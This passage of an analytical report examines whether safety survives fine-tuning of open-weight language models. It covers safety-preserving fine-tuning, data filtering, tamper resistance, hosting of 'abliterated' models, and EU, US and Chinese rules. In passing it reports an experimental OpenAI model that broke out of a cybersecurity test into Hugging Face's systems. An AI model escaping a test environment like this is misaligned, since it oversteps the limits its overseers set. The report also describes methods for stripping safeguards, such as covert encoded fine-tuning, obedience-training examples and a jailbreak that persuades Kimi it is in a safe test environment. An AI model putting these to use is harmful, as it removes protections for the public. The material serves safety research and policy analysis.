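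The right mixture also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the safety examples and found that a setting suitable for code could fail for mathematics. Longer training also weakened the protection. On the code data, Llama with added safety examples fulfilled 20.0 percent of harmful requests after five passes and 38.5 percent after 20. It is therefore sensible to stop training once the task score no longer improves. According to *AsFT*, two methods that use added safety data worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates.

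Lowering the learning rate does not reduce accuracy if the original rate was too high. Going below the best rate for the task preserves more safety but reduces accuracy, and the 2023 tests did not measure how much accuracy is lost. Larger batches also reduced the loss of safety in those tests, but LoRA can learn less well with them.

### Limiting the direction of the update

Several methods remove the part of an update that is expected to reduce safety. Zhang's team estimates the safety direction from a single example of a refusal and removes whatever part of each task update points against it. In the two-weight example above, this turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). The team reports that the method recovers nearly all of the original safety without lowering task performance. *ASCENT* recalculates the safety direction periodically during training, then looks for an update close to the original that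 is predicted to harm safety less.

SafeLoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works after training and needs no data. It subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's and treats the difference as the safety directions. If the adapter's change to a matrix doesn't align well enough with those directions, SafeLoRA replaces the change with its projection onto them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this method. For both methods, the table shows the version with the highest task accuracy.

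| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful answers | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, science | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

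On mathematics, SafeLoRA made both larger models safer, while Llama's accuracy fell by less than a point and Qwen's rose. On science, both models became less accurate and less safe. One possible reason is that the difference between a base model and its chat version contains everything the developer taught the model in post-training, including how to follow instructions and format answers. Projecting an adapter onto that difference may remove parts that are useful for the task and keep changes unrelated to safety.

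A related method, SaLoRA, is designed to preserve the model's internal activity on safety prompts during training. In the experiment where ordinary LoRA raised a small Llama's refusal rate to 95 percent, SaLoRA raised it to 99 percent.

### Restoring refusals and testing the result

A developer can also add safety training after the task training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats a LoRA adapter trained on refusals as a patch and reports that it improves safety with negligible loss of general performance. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) makes a similar claim for models that write out their reasoning, which can get worse when safety training changes all their weights. Its safety scores come from Llama Guard, so they need the same caution as other results from that judge. A patch should come last because further fine-tuning can weaken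 the refusals again.

A merged model also needs its own safety test, even if each adapter has already been tested separately. Two adapters may each reduce safety too little for a test to detect, but if their changes point in the same direction, those changes add up in the merged model. Aharon and colleagues tested their merged models on mathematics and coding but not on safety, and they warn that a harmful adapter can pass both of their checks.

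The test should also check for excessive refusals, which a patch can cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity on the model's answers to catch incoherent text. If the model will only answer multiple-choice questions, they suggest putting the harmful requests in that form.

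## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a chat model can repair its refusals afterwards, but the company that released the model cannot make anyone do so or recall the weights. So before release, the company has to build in any safeguard it wants derived models to keep. Refusals alone are a poor choice. In a 2025 attempt to remove them from its own open model, OpenAI cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while keeping the model's general abilities.

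Developers have therefore tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or to train the weights to resist later changes. Before release, they can also estimate how dangerous a skilled user could make the model.

### Filtering the pretraining data

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". That is fair for a filter that runs on a company's server, since it isn't included in the download, and mostly fair for refusals. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, and a small update can bring it out again. If the model never learned the facts, an attacker has to teach it those facts, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

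O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by pretraining several models, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist text.

The filter used a list of terms that a Llama model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase. The weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the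 model.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

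O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the 24,453 sensitive documents for up to 10,000 updates, or about 305 million tokens, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. The published charts average the four runs, so they do not show whether LoRA was worse at restoring the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

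Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the amount used to pretrain the models. The researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred updates can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need to teach a model something truly dangerous. The experiment also used fairly weak models with no instruction training and tested them only on factual questions.

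### Knowledge in the prompt, and behaviour that needs no knowledge

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up what was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could read the paper directly, so the model adds little. That argument holds for looking up a fact, but less well for a task that requires combining many papers.

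Circuit breaking, a post-training method, helped with this weakness. It trains LoRA adapters so that harmful text produces internal activity unlike what it produced before, while ordinary text is processed as usual. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

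Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports further tests of one such model, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than its unfiltered counterpart. Filtering probably has this limit because laboratory facts appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can compose an insult or agree to a harmful request using ordinary language.

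Even for knowledge, a mild filter may do little. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025, for hazardous biology, cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models performed about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset may leave enough mentions of each fact for a large model to learn it. The models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of models that differed only in the filter.

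People who download a model usually cannot check how strict its filter was. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

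The drawbacks of filtering also depend on the subject. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. If that model's developer had filtered out knowledge of cyberattacks, the defenders would have lost that knowledge too, and a general benchmark might not have revealed the loss.

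### Removable modules

A newer approach lets a developer train on dangerous material and remove the knowledge afterwards. The American company AE Studio (2026) describes joint research with Anthropic on a method called GRAM, which keeps categories of knowledge such as advanced virology in separate modules. The developer deletes a module before publishing the weights and could presumably keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Ordinary filtering, by contrast, requires a separate pretraining run for each combination of permitted subjects.

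AE Studio, one of the method's developers, reports in a press release that one modular model matched several models trained separately, at every size tested, and that simulated attackers failed to train the knowledge back in. The release gives neither the size of the models nor the amount of retraining they withstood, so nobody can compare the method's durability with the 10,000 updates in *Deep Ignorance*.

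### Training weights to resist change

Ordinary safety training improves how a model behaves with its current weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to improve how it would behave after an attack. In outline, the training program minimises

L_use(W) + λ × average of L_harm(attack(W))

Here attack(W) stands for the weights after simulated hostile fine-tuning. L_harm is low if the attacked model still fails at the harmful task, L_use is low if the model does ordinary tasks well before the attack, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose two versions of a model both refuse every harmful request. After the simulated attack, one fulfils 80 percent of them and the other 30 percent (invented figures). Ordinary safety training rates the two versions equally, but this objective favours the second.

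Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method both to refusals and to restricting knowledge about weapons, and concluded that it was the first to remain robust under the tests they considered. That qualification matters because the program can simulate only a limited set of attacks, each short enough to repeat throughout training, and a real attacker can use others.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 study by Zora Che and colleagues later evaluated the method much less favourably. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Casper and another member of the *Deep Ignorance* team also worked on Che's study, so they were assessing a rival to the approach they later proposed. Qi and Wei's team shared no members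 with the *Deep Ignorance* team and reached a similar conclusion.

Other defences of this kind have not lasted long either. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine studies in which a few hundred fine-tuning updates or fewer undid existing safeguards. Pretraining builds a model's knowledge over hundreds of billions of tokens, and a short stage of post-training may only hide that knowledge without removing it.

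Developers of new defences often choose the attacks they test against, which makes claims of durability hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) describe a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, with dozens of proposed defences and little agreement on attacks or measurements. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models, including base models, instruction-trained models and models with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. A shared test prevents each team from choosing its own attacks, though it does not cover every possible attack.

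### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If no safeguard is sure to hold, a developer can assume that all of them will fail and ask how much harm the model could then do. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to pretrain a comparable model.

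They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | one point better on one, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | about equal on average |
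| Professional-level hacking challenges | worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks | neither succeeded without hints |

According to the paper's abstract, gpt-oss underperformed o3, but the SecureBio results are less clear-cut. In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, and extra training made no clear difference. Most of its failures there were general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

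OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiment and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The comparison with o3 puts gpt-oss below the High threshold, but only as far as these tests can measure it. It does not show that gpt-oss trailed the most capable closed model by a safe distance. By then, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

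Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in their biology tests, but they had not fine-tuned its rivals from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so they probably overstated its lead. Before gpt-oss was fine-tuned, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. They judged the added risk small and warned that their measurements were noisy.

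### How the estimate ages

The August 2025 result is a lower limit on what gpt-oss can be made to do, although OpenAI meant it as an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small training dataset and simple software tools, and they acknowledge that better ones might have brought out more ability. Methods for adapting the model also improve over time, and a fine-tuning method or teacher model from 2027 will work on the same downloaded files.

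The added risk can fall in the meantime, because an attacker has little reason to improve an old model when a stronger one is free. By September 2026, Mozilla put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones on measures of general ability. If that lag had applied in 2025, an open model with the general ability of ChatGPT Agent would have appeared by the end of that year. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, but a comparison with o3 would be little evidence of the safety of a leading open model released today.

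If a developer only compares each release with existing open models, every new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the series may still pass the High level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods.

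### Open releases in 2026

Few developers test their open models this way, as the count in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* showed. Outside safety testing, like the testing Thinking Machines Lab planned for Inkling 2 Small, may not include fine-tuning the model to make it harmful.

The most prominent open release of the year was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in July, as GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported. A commentary in Just Security, which argues for testing Chinese models and possibly restricting them, claims that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. That claim is too general to show what Moonshot did internally. According to another Just Security commentary, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment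 from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the American standards agency NIST carried out a preliminary analysis of it.

Some organisations want to make open models safer after their release. News reports in September 2026 described a collaboration on this between Hugging Face, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Base Labs (the research lab of the hosting company Baseten). Base Labs' *Our research agenda* promises a "safety stack" for open models, which would address hidden trigger words and censorship and train the models towards chosen values. Companies that distrust a model's original developer could then use the modified version. However, an attacker could still download the original, and later fine-tuning could weaken the added training like any other.

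In its founding statement, *A note from the lab*, Base Labs promises to publish all its results, including negative ones. By 3 December 2026, it had listed six publications, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and distillation, and none had a title about safety.

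## Who oversees a derived model

Any safeguard built into open weights may not survive later fine-tuning, so further protection depends on people who check or restrict the derived models. The company that trained the base model, the site that hosts the files, the service that runs the fine-tuning, the business that uses the model, and the government could each do some of this work.

### The base developer

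A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported accounts. Moonshot AI cannot watch for misuse of a copy of its Kimi model that runs on somebody else's hardware.

Even when outsiders report a weakness, the developer can do little about existing copies. The security company Mindgard took a week to bypass Kimi 2.6's restrictions, partly by telling it that it was in a safe test environment. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told the developer, Moonshot, but had not heard back when CBS News published its account. Moonshot could fix the fault in a new version, but anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

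The developer can still rely on its licence, which may forbid certain uses and require derived models to carry the same terms. To enforce these terms, it has to find the derived model, show where it came from and take legal action, perhaps in another country. Many uploaders already replace the original licence with a looser one. A licence may deter a company with assets to lose, but it is unlikely to stop someone planning a cyberattack.

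A hub can enforce such terms for the developer. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder took down one model partly because its political purpose breached the terms of the software it was built on. Very similar models of Joe Biden stayed online.

### Hugging Face and the models without safeguards

A hub can see a model's name, description and files, and it can delete them. Some uploaders advertise that a model no longer refuses requests. They often call it "abliterated", which usually means that someone has edited its weights to remove refusals. The method draws on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused.

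*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (the name of a program that removes refusals) in July 2026. CBS News reports more than 8,000 results for the search term "abliterated" alone. Both figures probably include several quantized copies of the same models, and both miss unlabeled models that have had their refusals removed.

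Hugging Face prohibits "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), and can remove files and suspend accounts. But a model that answers every question is not necessarily designed to write malware, so Hugging Face has to decide whether the rule covers such a model.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had described in the name as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Audnai still offers another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accept certain conditions, and claims that it refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. A different uploader advertises a GLM-5.3 derivative for offensive cybersecurity and claims that it produced working ransomware in tests. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one such model and not others, but the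 company did not respond. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by their descriptions, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing less explicit names.

In tests that Anthropic published in September, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. These results do not show that removing the restrictions improved the exploits.

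Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the result to everybody. He also considers such models useful to professionals who investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the investigation. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk. Download counts cannot settle this, because they do not show how people use a model.

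### Adapters that break a clear rule

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, so image adapters are a simpler test of its enforcement. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes a user who had uploaded more than a dozen LoRA adapters for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. The company had removed some similar adapters after earlier press investigations, but most of their uploaders still appeared to have accounts.

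Removing a file from one site may only move it to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced the models to Civitai, which had banned them under pressure from payment processors. Users organised to archive the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which let people run models in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics asked nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. AI Forensics then ran its own Space, which recorded requests without generating pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that this Space received 1,081 submissions in a week, 73 percent of them sexual. Of those sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026)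 raised the Spaces findings in a letter to Hugging Face on 30 July.

AI Forensics later built a prototype that found such Spaces automatically, which suggests that a hub does not have to wait for complaints. Hugging Face could test text models too. At the earlier estimate of 18 cents per model to run and label 440 harmful requests, checking 10,000 models of 8 billion parameters would cost about $1,800. The real cost would be higher because that estimate assumes each model is already loaded on a server, but a company of this size could still afford to test a sample. Deciding what to do with a model that fails would be harder, since Hugging Face does not forbid models merely for answering harmful requests.

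### What a training service can screen

A training service can intervene before the derived model exists. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would check customers' training data with its moderation tools. OpenAI also keeps the resulting weights on its own servers, so it can monitor the model in use and withdraw it.

Checking the training data catches openly harmful examples, but customers have found ways around it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but taught it to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The model then fulfilled most of the harmful requests it received. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to read and write in a code, then trained it on harmful conversations in that code. It acted on harmful instructions 99 percent of the time, and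 safety tests in ordinary English did not reveal the problem.

Thinking Machines Lab's GPUs compute the gradients for training jobs on Tinker, its hosted service, so the company receives the training text and, in reinforcement learning, the advantage of each answer. It could notice, for example, that a customer was rewarding a model for giving instructions for break-ins. But customers can download their adapters, and after that the company knows no more about how they are used than any other developer of open models would. Its best opportunity to check an adapter is therefore during training.

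If either kind of service refuses a customer, the customer can still rent GPUs elsewhere and train an open model with free software.

### The deployer

The business that deploys a model decides which tools the model gets and can see what people ask it to do, so a deployer that wants to prevent harm is the best placed of these parties to notice it. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let the model run code or open files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face points to the permissions an agent receives and to sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what it can reach, both of which the deployer controls.

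Deployers often know little about how the model was made. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Some deployers also neglect checks they could run themselves. AI Forensics found that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited had any output moderation.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that use models for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone who makes a system high-risk by modifying it or changing its purpose may become its legal provider. A company that uses a small adapter to choose between applicants could therefore take on large obligations. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into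 Force* (2026).

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who has these duties after somebody fine-tunes a model.

The main guidance on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). When a developer uploads its own model to a hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's (2025) indicative test is whether the modification took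 more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

An example shows how far an ordinary LoRA run is from that line. A model with 8 billion parameters is pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned with LoRA on 100 million. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for each of the three large calculations described earlier. LoRA skips one of the three, so it takes about four.

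| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 8 billion × 15.6 trillion | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| One third of pretraining | | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| LoRA run | 4 × 8 billion × 100 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The developer would have to train on about 78,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. That is 7.8 trillion tokens, half the number used to pretrain the base model. Full RLHF usually stays below the threshold too, and InstructGPT's was far below it.

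A modifier who does not know how much computing was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold is still about 10,000 times the computing used in the LoRA run.

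The amount of computing used in a modification is a reasonable guide to how much it could add to a model, but it poorly predicts what the modification removes. A short training run can weaken refusals, and merging two models requires no training. The European Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model, because the underlying test includes a change in systemic risk. That seems unlikely, since the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition and adds that most fine-tuning falls below it.

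A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. This suggests that it expects the developer to account for smaller ones, which would include attempts to remove refusals from open weights.

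It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a model is fine-tuned through a closed service. The Commission would decide case by case, and may take into account who controls the weights. The case for treating a customer as the modifier is much stronger if they download a LoRA adapter and combine it with open weights than if they can only use the result through an API.

The Commission had not replaced the guidelines by May 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, officials have mainly relied on technical discussions with companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, although experts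 and EU governments had urged it to. Raising that threshold would also raise the fixed threshold for people who modify models with systemic risk.

A newer EU ban applies regardless of how much computing was used. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The ban clearly covers an app that generates such material, but it is less clear whether an adapter file counts as an AI system, since it cannot generate anything without its base model.

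### The United States and China

The federal debate in the United States has focused more on Chinese models than on who is responsible for derived models. The Trump administration has weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models in 2025. Under such a block, officials would have to decide whether American models derived from Qwen count as Chinese, but many derived models have no recorded parent.

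California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That threshold is over 100 times the number of operations used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. The total includes a developer's own later fine-tuning, but somebody who trains a LoRA adapter for another company's model is far below the threshold.

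China's main rules, the interim measures in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A company that offers generative AI to people in China is responsible for the content it produces, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. A chatbot made with a tiny adapter can therefore fall under these rules, even though the same adapter would not make its developer a provider in the EU. Under a 2024 technical document, companies that build on somebody else's model are to choose one already registered with the authorities. The measures do not cover research that the public cannot use, and they give little protection to people abroad who download Chinese weights.

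### The open letter of July 2026

The debut of Kimi K3, which nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost, intensified the argument about open weights. On 24 July, technology companies defended open models in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later it had 77 signatories (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*). By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

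The signatories argue that open weights give more organisations access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

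Both sides have commercial interests. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) questioned whether the signatories' support was genuine. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones, although Amodei denies that protecting American AI companies is his goal. The two sides disagree about whether open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers, which is a narrower dispute than the publicity suggested.

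### Defenders and attackers

The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this claim, since it had to use a Chinese open model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

This is only one case, and closed-model companies could give vetted defenders a less restricted version. Foerster says some already offer special access for research on defence, but academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. An organisation under attack may also have no time to apply. Open weights have an advantage here. The episode is weaker evidence for hosting abliterated models, because Hall does not say that Hugging Face needed one.

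Attackers can use the same models. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, said in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "with no guardrails". In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws before somebody exploits them. Amodei expects biology to be different, since an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This difference is a reason to treat dangerous biological knowledge separately, but it has little bearing on a model that is only good at programming. He presents the danger as a worry that tests should settle, and OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test did not find that level of ability in gpt-oss.

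Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for abilities that downloaded models already have, but less so for an ability that no open model has yet, because the first release would make it newly available.

### Many independent teams

Outsiders who study open weights can learn things that the original developer might never test or publish. Nief and colleagues needed open models to examine how LoRA affects subliminal learning. Comparing different teams' runs on the same Qwen model also showed that a high rank alone does not make training collapse. Researchers who have only API access cannot run most of these experiments.

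The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, in which many people find and repair faults. The comparison works better for finding faults than for repairing them. Software users can install a published correction, but correcting a base model does not change the models already derived from it. The developers of those models would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model, and somebody who wants the fault can keep the old weights.

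Even with many teams working on open models, each derived model may get few checks. Few model cards for derived models mention safety. Researchers tend to study well-known base models, while a company may be using an obscure fine-tune that nobody else has examined. The letter's warning about dependence on a few closed models also applies partly to open ones, since developers make most new derivatives from a handful of families.

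### Testing before release

Amodei's proposal would require testing the most capable models and exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. For an open model, the tester would also have to try the kind of hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, and the result would still become outdated as fine-tuning methods improve.

The tests would also have to be worldwide to work, and Amodei accepts that this would require China's cooperation. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without China's cooperation, the rule would bind American developers while people continued to download untested Chinese models.

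Even when open and closed models are tested equally, a mistake is more serious with an open one. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open one can only warn people and stop distributing its own copy. It is therefore reasonable to require a larger margin of safety before a company publishes the weights of a very capable model, without applying the same requirement to every small adapter.
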